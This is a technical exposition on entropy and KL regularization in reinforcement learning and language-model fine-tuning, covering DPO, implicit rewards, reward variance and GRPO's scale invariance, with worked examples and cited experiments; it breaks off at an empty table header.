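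Mohammadpour and colleagues judge a regularizer by its range, the gap between its largest and smallest values. Entropy and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy both have a range of log n, so they are equal by that measure. Yet in this example the KL penalty gives the junction no advantage. It is instead biased against states where only a few of many actions are good. If one exit out of 100 is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the junction's soft value at β = 1 is 10.0 with an entropy bonus and 5.4 with the KL penalty.

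In one of their experiments, an agent has to cross an n-dimensional grid. It can move up or down in each dimension, which gives it 2n actions, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. At a temperature of 0.4, the agent with the plain entropy bonus took very long to reach the goal once n exceeded 6. The entropy bonus per step is at most 0.4 log(2n), which is 0.99 for six dimensions and 1.06 for seven, so from seven dimensions on, the bonus for moving at random exceeds the step penalty. Dividing the temperature by log(2n) limits the bonus to 0.4 per step.

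Their other test with discrete actions was a drug-design task, where the agent assembles molecules from fragments and the number of possible additions varies. Earlier researchers had left the entropy-regularized method out of their comparison because it was unstable and tended to build large molecules. With the divided temperature, it found many distinct high-scoring molecules, and its median reward was higher than that of the plain version and of GFlowNets, a method designed for such tasks. But dividing by log n also lowers the temperature in every state with three or more actions, so part of the gain may come from weaker regularization overall.

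### Changing the units of an action

For a continuous action a, such as a speed, the policy is a probability density and its entropy is −∫ π(a) log π(a) da. Let u = g(a) be the same action in other units. A narrow range of width da becomes one of width |g′(a)| da with the same probability, so the density becomes π(a)/|g′(a)|. Taking the logarithm and averaging gives

entropy in u = entropy in a + E[ log |g′(a)| ].

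The change of units therefore adds β log |g′(a)| to the reward.

Suppose a courier picks a speed between 1 and 10 metres per second, and every speed earns the same reward. The best policy is uniform over speeds, so the courier goes faster than 5.5 metres per second half the time. If the designer instead describes the action by its pace, in seconds per metre, then g(a) = 1/a and the added reward is −2β log a. The courier now chooses uniformly between 0.1 and 1 second per metre and goes faster than 5.5 metres per second only 9% of the time.

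A KL penalty avoids this if the designer converts the reference along with the policy, because both densities are then divided by |g′(a)|, which cancels in their ratio. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the entropy bonus for continuous actions as a KL penalty with the same base density in every state. Choosing units for the bonus therefore means choosing the scale on which this density is uniform. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) finds a uniform reference hard to motivate, particularly when there are many possible actions or many dimensions.

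The range of actions can also affect whether a best policy exists. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that if the reference is a probability distribution and rewards are bounded above, there is a unique best policy. An entropy bonus on an unbounded range doesn't guarantee this. If all speeds from zero to infinity earned the same reward, the courier could always raise its entropy by spreading its choices more widely, so no policy would be best.

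A linear change of units, u = ka, adds only the constant β log |k| to the reward. Mohammadpour and colleagues argue that expressing a robot's acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared should not change its optimal policy. Here k ≈ 11,800, so the change adds about 9.4β per step for each action dimension. In a task of fixed length, every policy gains the same total, so the optimal policy stays the same. If the robot can end the task, the constant rewards it for continuing, like the extra point per step that kept the courier at the depot.

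Linear changes also matter when the algorithm adjusts the temperature to hold entropy at a fixed target. A common target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −1 nat for a single action. A uniform policy over a range of width w has an entropy of log w. For actions between −1 and 1 the maximum is 0.69, so the target is within reach. For actions between −0.005 and 0.005 the maximum is −4.6, and the temperature rises without limit. (The paper gives this maximum as −2, which is the base-10 logarithm, but its conclusion holds.)

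Mohammadpour and colleagues propose a target entropy that is a weighted average of the uniform policy's entropy, with a weight of about 0.77, and the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy, which they define as uniform over a width of 0.001. A policy can reach this target on any range wider than 0.001, but the target still depends partly on units. Switching from metres to centimetres raises every policy's entropy by 4.6 nats but raises the target by only 3.5 nats, unless the designer also converts the 0.001.

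They tested both proposals on simulated robots from the DeepMind control suite. When action ranges were too narrow for the common target, the temperature became very high and learning failed. At a fixed temperature of 0.25, dividing by the range of the entropy did not hurt and often helped. The second result is hard to interpret because the division lowers the temperature, from 0.25 to about 0.03 for one action between −1 and 1.

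### Entropy and KL in fine-tuning

For a language model, the action set contains every possible text, and almost all of them are nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵³ texts of 53 tokens. The natural logarithm of this number is about 573, so at β = 0.05 an entropy bonus favours nonsense as a group by up to 29 points of reward. A KL penalty counters this because the reference policy gives nonsense very little probability.

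Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the two regularizers by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using scores from a reward model. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries. The main danger in such training is overoptimization, where the reward model's scores keep rising while the summaries get worse.

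At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models trained stably with a KL penalty but overoptimized with an entropy bonus. With the entropy bonus, the smallest and largest models trained stably at 10⁻⁷, though the smallest did about as well without it. The middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, overoptimized with all six entropy coefficients, even at half that rate, and never beat its starting point. Each setting ran only once, so this odd result could be chance.

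Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by saying that the KL term pulls a drifting model back towards the reference and entropy does not. Entropy instead pulls the model towards the uniform policy, which for a language model means random tokens.

However, the entropy term was much weaker than the KL term in this comparison. To stop the model from increasing its entropy bonus by writing longer responses, the researchers divided the entropy term by response length, but they did not divide the KL term. For a 53-token summary, even their largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, puts a weight of only 0.009 on the log-probability of the response, compared with 0.05 in the KL runs. The entropy runs were therefore almost unregularized, which may be why they overoptimized and why removing the bonus made so little difference.

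The researchers also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that the model earned reward for low entropy. At the higher learning rate, this kept the smallest model stable with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, but no coefficient gave stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. So the evidence that the entropy bonus causes the failure comes mainly from one model size.

Training without a reference policy can work when the model learns from a fixed set of responses. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a popular method of this kind, can be derived from the entropy-regularized objective by adding length normalization and a required margin between better and worse responses. They suggest that the fixed data and the margin partly replace the reference policy. In their runs with the smallest model, SimPO performed well at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ but overoptimized at 10⁻⁶ with every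 margin they tried.

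## What a fine-tuned language model reveals about its reward model

If the reference policy acts as an extra reward of β log π_ref, then taking it out of a fine-tuned model should leave the reward that drove the training. The formula derived earlier confirms this for the exact solution π*, up to a constant for each prompt:

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

Researchers call the left side the implicit reward. Anyone who can compute a response's probability under both models can calculate it without access to the reward model. In the example with responses A, B and C, fine-tuning at β = 1 moves the probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The implicit rewards are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44, which are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 0.56.

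The left side can be computed for any model, but it need not match r if training stopped far from π*. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it is undefined for responses the reference never produces and unreliable for those it produces very rarely.

### Direct preference optimization

Training on human preferences usually has two stages. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on that reward, with a KL penalty. The first stage needs a formula that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

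probability of choosing y over y′ = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Under this model, people choose the better response 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point, and 88% of the time when it is better by 2 points.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two stages. Replace each reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels, and the formula contains only the language model and its reference. Developers can then adjust the language model directly until it predicts the observed choices well. For a pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

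−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The size of the step is proportional to β times the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. At the start the model equals its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and this probability is 1/2. The probability shrinks towards zero as the implicit reward of y_w rises further above that of y_l. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

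Two lemmas justify the substitution. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. According to the lemmas, equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and, as shown earlier, have the same KL-regularized best policy. It is therefore enough to find any reward in the right equivalence class. Rafailov and colleagues then prove that, under mild assumptions, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), for which Z(x) = 1. Each class has only one such reward, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes Z(x). In the example, its values are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44.

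Rescaling a reward moves it to a different class, because the rescaled reward predicts different choice frequencies. As in the earlier models of choice, these frequencies fix the scale of the reward only relative to the noise in people's choices. The developer still chooses the temperature β. With enough data and perfect training, a smaller β gives a more extreme policy but the same implicit reward.

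This argument holds only if the comparisons cover all responses. Suppose people compare only A and B, and 73% choose B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and is lowest when that ratio is 0.97. The policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) has this ratio, but so does (0.051, 0.049, 0.90), which almost always gives C. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference is 2.39 nats, compared with 0.25 for the first, and its implicit reward for C is 2.89, although nobody judged C. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty would sample C and penalize the divergence. Raheja and Pochhi make the related point that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at its optimum, not during optimization.

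### A disputed condition for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and reward-model training pursue the same objective only if every pair in the data satisfies

log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )/β.

This is the earlier rule for when one response overtakes another, and it requires the regularized best policy to give the preferred response the higher probability. The reference can favour the worse response, but only by less than the reward gap divided by β. In the example, the pair B and A violates the condition because the reference's log-ratio is −1.03 and the reward gap is 1.

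According to Yang and colleagues, reinforcement learning in that case still finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, whereas DPO only improves the preferred response's odds relative to the reference model. A model can therefore reduce its DPO loss while still giving the worse response a higher probability than the preferred one.

The best policy favours the preferred response exactly when the condition holds, but the equivalence doesn't depend on the condition, because the formula can be inverted for any reference that gives every response some probability. If 73% of people choose B over A, DPO's expected loss is lowest when B is 0.97 times as likely as A, and π* has exactly this ratio, so both methods leave A slightly more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce a policy that favours the worse response, and they call that policy optimal.

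A more serious problem arises when each pair has a single label, or when all judges agree. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Fisch and colleagues (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and that even preferred responses can end up with almost no probability. A separate reward model has the same loss, so its reward gap would also grow without limit if nothing restrained it. In practice, the result depends on when training stops and how each network generalizes, and these can differ between the two methods even when the condition holds.

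As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that push the preferred response ahead. Wherever such a constraint changes the policy, it no longer has the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, so the policy's implicit reward no longer equals r plus a constant.

### One policy, many rewards

Without the reference and the temperature, a model's probabilities say very little about its reward. The model reveals only log π*(y|x), which equals log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). Many combinations of reference, temperature and reward add up to the same total. Each row of the table leads to the policy (0.40, 0.39, 0.21):

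| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | β | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0, −0.03, −0.64 |
| 0.46, 0.45, 0.09 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | any | 0, 0, 0 |

With the original reference, C is the best response and A the worst, but with a uniform reference they swap places. Someone who knows the model but not its reference therefore can't tell which response the reward function scores highest.

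One can also choose any finite reward r and any β, then solve for the reference that leads to the given policy π. That reference is proportional to π exp(−r/β). The fourth row was computed this way, with a reward of 1 for C and 0 for the others.

If the reference model is known, a wrong β only rescales the reward differences between responses and leaves their order correct.

The right reference may be hard to identify, because a typical language model first learns to predict text, then imitates good answers, and may then go through several rounds of preference training. If an observer uses the model from before the imitation stage (π_pre) instead of the true reference, the implicit reward gains an extra term, β log(π_ref/π_pre). A style learned from imitation then looks like something the reward model favoured. Developers sometimes have to use a substitute reference too. When the model that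 produced the compared responses was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues trained a substitute on the preferred responses.

As shown earlier, every policy that gives all responses a positive probability is optimal for some reward with an entropy bonus. The same is true with a KL penalty, for any β and any reference that also gives all responses a positive probability. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) identify one reward for which a model is the best policy, namely the model's own implicit reward.

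The result holds for a model with random weights, a model that has only learned to imitate text, and a model whose training stopped halfway. So the fact that a model is optimal for its implicit reward is no evidence of how it was trained.

Yamashita and colleagues, for example, train models on comparisons between outputs rather than on a reward function. The comparisons come from tasks with several automatic checks, such as a set of tests for a program. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 is better than one that passes only test 1, but neither is comparable with one that passes only test 3. The loss uses implicit rewards to compute the probability that all the established comparisons hold, and leaves the order of incomparable programs open. With a single comparison, it reduces to the DPO loss. After training, the implicit reward still assigns a number to every program, so it also ranks programs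 that the tests left unranked. That part of the ranking comes from the starting model and from how the network generalizes.

If a model was trained without a KL penalty, it has no β for converting log-ratios into rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi kept it for stability. An observer can still compare a model trained this way with its starting point, but the solution formula gives no reason to expect the log-ratios to be proportional to reward.

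### Ranking by implicit reward or by probability

The implicit reward ranks responses by how much training raised their probabilities relative to the reference. The model's own probabilities, which determine what it writes, can rank the responses in the opposite order, even if the model is perfectly trained. In the example, the implicit reward correctly ranks C above B above A, while the probabilities reverse that order.

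Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other one. For open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, it was below 60% on most of the common preference datasets.

A low score could be due to a poor reference model, so Chen and colleagues also calculated the score that perfect training would give. If a fraction α of people prefer y_w, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(α/(1 − α)), and perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of y_w over y_l by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). If three quarters of people prefer y_w and β is 0.1, this factor is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The trained model then gives y_w the higher probability unless the reference model made it more than 59,049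 times less likely than y_l. The probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by more than this, so even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order.

The researchers compared the two scores on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with several human judgements per pair. They calculated the ideal for a range of temperatures:

| Model | Measured ranking accuracy | Ideal: lowest, median and highest |
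|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90%, 99%, 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91%, 99%, 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91%, 99%, 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67%, 93%, 100% |

Length explains part of the shortfall, because people tend to prefer longer responses and each extra token lowers a response's probability. Dividing the log-probability by length raises Zephyr's accuracy to 54%, but the median ideal accuracy under this measure is 98%, so most of the gap remains.

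The size of the gap suggests incomplete optimization more than errors in the reference. The ideal already includes the reference's errors, which for Zephyr lower it by at most ten points at any of the temperatures considered. However, the ideal may be somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues set α just below 1 where all judges agreed, which implies a very large reward difference from only a few votes. The models may also have trained on quite different data, so some of the gap could be a failure to generalize.

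To rule out the second explanation, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO and examined pairs from the training data. When the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs its reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the gap between the responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

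Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model's log-probability is c nats higher for the worse response than for the better one, the fine-tuned model ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.13 when c is 20 and to 0.007 when c is 50. They conclude that DPO's objective is unsuited to correcting rankings. The reference does make some pairs hard to correct, but their own ideal scores imply that the objective's optimum includes most of the corrections and that training stops before reaching it.

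A model with low ranking accuracy is not necessarily bad. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own responses rose together at first, but later quality fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against using ranking accuracy to measure quality. Their figures are also for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

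### How well implicit rewards generalize

More recently, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the other ranking, by implicit reward, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models built from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons with the same loss. An explicit reward model's score is a linear function of the hidden representation, the internal vector that the network computes for the prompt and response.

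The table gives the average share of unseen pairs that each kind ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
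| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics from another source | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Implicit rewards did worse when the meaning was familiar but the wording was new, and better when models trained on chat were used to score mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues explain the weakness by analysing a single training step with the hidden representations held fixed. When an explicit reward model is trained to prefer one response to another, the score of any third response rises if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the other. Representations capture meaning, so the scores of paraphrases tend to rise together. An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which sum to 1 at each position. If "yes" and "certainly" could both come next, raising the probability of one tends to lower the probability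 of the other.

In an extreme test, researchers trained models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases of the responses perfectly, but implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

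These results limit what an observer can infer from a real model. In the exact solution, two responses with equal rewards have equal implicit rewards, even if one uses rare words. In these models, however, a difference in implicit reward may reflect the wording of the training data rather than the reward implied by the comparisons.

An accurate implicit reward also doesn't guarantee good responses. Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but the model generated no correct routes.

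A fine-tuned model's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even if the model rarely produces a correct response. It can be proved that making the implicit reward of every correct response at least δ higher than that of every incorrect one requires raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still need about 45 million attempts.

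### Reward variance and the speed of training

Reinforcement learning can miss the exact solution too. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the known true reward. At every KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO received the classifier's reward directly. The exact solution has the highest possible reward for its KL divergence, so these PPO runs cannot have reached the optimum of their own objective.

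*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies low reward variance as one reason for slow progress. Reward variance is the variance of the reward across the current model's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. When it is low, the model's usual responses all score about the same, so there is little to learn from comparing them.

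If everything else stays the same, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. A small variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly once training begins. The bound holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

Suppose a reward model gives outputs A, B and C scores of 0, 0.01 and 1. If a language model produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the reward variance is about 0.047. If another produces C once in a million attempts and otherwise produces A and B in the same proportions, the variance is about 0.00002. The reward model ranks the outputs the same way for both, but the minimum training time is about 13 times as long for the second. A reward model that suits one language model may therefore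 not suit another.

A more accurate reward model can even be worse for training. A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, shows that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one whose accuracy is at most 2/n, where n is the number of possible responses. This holds even when progress is measured by the true reward. A reward model that correctly puts the best response first but ranks all other pairs wrongly has an accuracy of exactly 2/n. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward model with higher variance can produce better results than training on the true reward.

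Scale also matters here, because multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c². If the other terms in the bound stay fixed, dividing all rewards by 1,000 makes the minimum training time 100 times as long. The researchers normalized the rewards in their experiments, so differences in scale between reward models can't explain the results.

If training ends after a fixed number of steps, a model that learned slowly will be closer to its reference than π* is. An observer who inverts the formula will then tend to underestimate the reward differences. The observer cannot detect this error from the model's probabilities, because an unfinished model is also optimal for its own implicit reward.

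### Resetting the reference

Some developers replace the reference with the current model at intervals during training. If each round reaches its exact solution, the effect is easy to calculate. The first round multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalizes. The second round starts from that policy and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the weight of each response is

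π_ref(y|x) exp( kr(x, y)/β ),

so the policy is the same as after a single round with temperature β/k. In the example, two rounds at β = 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, exactly as doubling the rewards did. An observer who compares this model with the reference of the second round recovers the original reward differences. One who compares it with the first reference and uses the same β finds differences twice as large.

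Ackermann and colleagues tested whether real training behaves this way. They trained Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model played the part of the true reward: it labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and it judged the final summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries that it preferred to a reference summary:

| Model | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
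|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably and made no difference to the fourth. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also tried a range of temperatures with a fixed reference, and none achieved as high a true reward as resets did. This suggests that resets do more than lower the effective temperature, since otherwise a fixed reference with a smaller β should do equally well.

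Their explanation is that resets change the path of training. The gradient jumps after each reset and then shrinks, and the smaller reward model's errors on the policy's current responses decrease as it does. They argue that long rounds move the policy into flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward and the reward model is more reliable. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so the support for language models comes from the experiments. Training with resets also takes many more update steps, which may account for some of the gain.

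The advantage did not carry over to general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty.

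## Training and sampling methods that ignore the scale of the reward

Rescaling a reward changes the regularized policy because β stays fixed while the reward changes. A method can avoid this by scaling β with the reward, or by removing the reward's scale before applying β. Several common methods do one of these, though their designers mostly wanted stable training or comparable runs. Some are invariant only to a change of units, while others depend only on the order of the rewards.

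### A KL budget in place of a penalty

Instead of charging for divergence, a developer can set an upper limit κ on it and maximize expected reward within that limit:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ.

Doubling r doubles every policy's expected reward but leaves the limit κ on the divergence unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. This policy can be found by attaching a multiplier β to the constraint. For any given β, the solution is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, as before, and β is chosen so that the divergence equals κ. The temperature β is now calculated rather than set in advance, and it doubles when the rewards double.

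In the example with responses A, B and C, a budget of 0.252 nats gives β = 1 for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 2 for rewards of 0, 2 and 4. The policy is (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) both times. Increasing transformations other than scaling and shifting can still change the policy. If the original rewards are squared to give 0, 1 and 4, the same budget gives (0.47, 0.28, 0.25), because the gap between C and B is now larger relative to the gap between B and A.

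With many prompts, the limit can apply to the average divergence or to each prompt separately. Suppose two equally common prompts both have the reference probabilities of the example, but the first has rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the second has rewards of 0, 2 and 4. A limit of 0.252 nats on each prompt gives both the same policy, with a different β for each. A limit of 0.252 nats on the average gives both the same β, about 1.60, but different policies. The first prompt's policy is then (0.52, 0.35, 0.13), with a divergence of 0.09 nats, and the second's is (0.32, 0.40, 0.28), with a divergence of 0.42 nats.

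If training limits the average divergence across prompts, multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change the optimal policy, but the policy can still diverge more on prompts where more reward is at stake. If each prompt has its own limit, the optimal policy stays the same even when each prompt's rewards are multiplied by a different positive factor, so any information in the reward scale about which prompts matter more is lost.

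### Entropy targets and adaptive penalties

In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed temperature of their earlier algorithm with a minimum entropy. The agent maximizes its expected return while keeping its policy's entropy at each step, averaged over the states it may be in, at or above a target. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. After each policy update, the algorithm raises the temperature slightly if the entropy is below the target and lowers it slightly if the entropy is above.

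If the entropy target leads to a temperature of 1 for a courier paid in dollars, it leads to 100 for one paid in cents, and both couriers behave alike. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target for the average entropy across states, rather than in each state, so that the agent could act more randomly where the best action is uncertain and less randomly where good and bad actions clearly differ. In their simulations, the automatic temperature worked well on every robot, whereas the fixed temperature had needed tuning for each one.

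The invariance to reward scale holds for the exact solution. During training, the temperature takes time to reach its new value after the reward is rescaled, because the size of each temperature step depends on the entropy and not on the reward. Mohammadpour and colleagues found that the entropy target also depends on the units of the actions.

Fine-tuning has a close counterpart. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. The controller computes the relative error

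e = (KL − target)/target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. (The constant 0.1 is the value in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which traces the idea to an adaptive variant of PPO.) Since the controller measures divergence across prompts, it enforces an average budget.

Each update changes β by at most 2%, so if the rewards double, β takes at least about 35 updates to double as well. A hundredfold change would take more than 230. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller in which the model drifted far from the original and the reward then fell midway through training. It attributes the fall to the penalty, which grew with the drift until it dominated the reward. A slow controller could produce this pattern if the model moves well past the target before β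 catches up.

### Standardizing rewards over a dataset

A simpler approach leaves β fixed and rescales the reward before training:

r̃ = (r − m)/s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over a set of prompts and responses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this to compare several reward models. They ran the initial language model on all training prompts, estimated m and s for each reward model, and kept the normalization during training. The same β then meant roughly the same thing for each reward model.

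Training on r̃ with temperature β is the same as training on r with temperature βs. In the A-B-C example, the rewards have a standard deviation of s = 0.57 under the reference, so β = 1 acts like β = 0.57 and gives probabilities of about (0.19, 0.38, 0.44). Doubling the rewards also doubles s, so r̃ and the resulting probabilities stay the same.

However, standardization can break an invariance that holds under the KL penalty. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt normally leaves the policy unchanged, but here it can change s. Suppose half of the prompts have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the other half have 10, 11 and 12. The standard deviation over all of them is 5.03, mostly because of the difference between the two halves, so the policy moves only from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.65, 0.28, 0.07). Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the spread avoids this. *C-GRPO* (2026)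 does so within each training batch and then divides by the spread of the whole batch.

### GRPO and the spread within a prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) goes further and standardizes each prompt separately. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all rewards in the group are equal, every advantage is defined as zero. Multiplying the rewards for a prompt by a positive factor, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any advantage, and the factor and constant can differ between prompts.

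GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation and then subtracts the KL penalty. Because the penalty is not divided too, the division changes the balance between reward and penalty, and therefore the policy that maximizes the objective. If the penalty were part of the reward, both would be scaled together and the balance would stay the same.

Binary rewards show the size of the effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model has a pass rate of p, meaning it answers correctly with probability p. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.3 at p = 0.1. Dividing the rewards by the standard deviation widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2 at p = 0.5, and to 3.33 at p = 0.1. If β = 1 and the standard deviation is held at its initial value, a pass rate of 0.5 rises to 0.88, compared with 0.73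 for raw rewards. A pass rate of 0.1 rises to 0.76, compared with 0.23.

The harder prompt gains far more because, when β is large, standardization makes the KL divergence between the initial and the best policy roughly equal across prompts. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if rewards are standardized by their standard deviation under the initial policy, this divergence is 1/(2β²) plus smaller terms, whatever the pass rate. At β = 10, it is 0.0050 and 0.0060 nats for the two prompts above. At β = 1, the approximation is poor, and the divergences are 0.33 and 1.21 nats.

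### Where GRPO settles

GRPO recomputes the spread as the policy changes. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analysed its stationary policies, which are the policies that maximize the objective when the sampled responses come from the same policy. For large groups, every response with positive probability must satisfy

π(y|x) [ 1 − (r(x, y) − E[r])/(βσ) ] = π_ref(y|x),

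where E[r] and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π. The reward enters only through r/(βσ), so the effective temperature is βσ. It grows with the rewards, as with a KL budget. But it also shrinks as the policy concentrates on one response, so the penalty weakens just when the policy has moved far from the reference.

The formula is not exponential because, at a stationary policy, GRPO's penalty behaves like the reversed divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues also describe this behavior, which may be accidental. The fourth column below comes from Vojnovic and Yun's solution for one better and one worse answer. The last column follows from the usual divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) with a spread that changes during training.

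| Initial pass rate | Raw reward, usual KL | Initial spread, usual KL | Current spread, GRPO's penalty | Current spread, usual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
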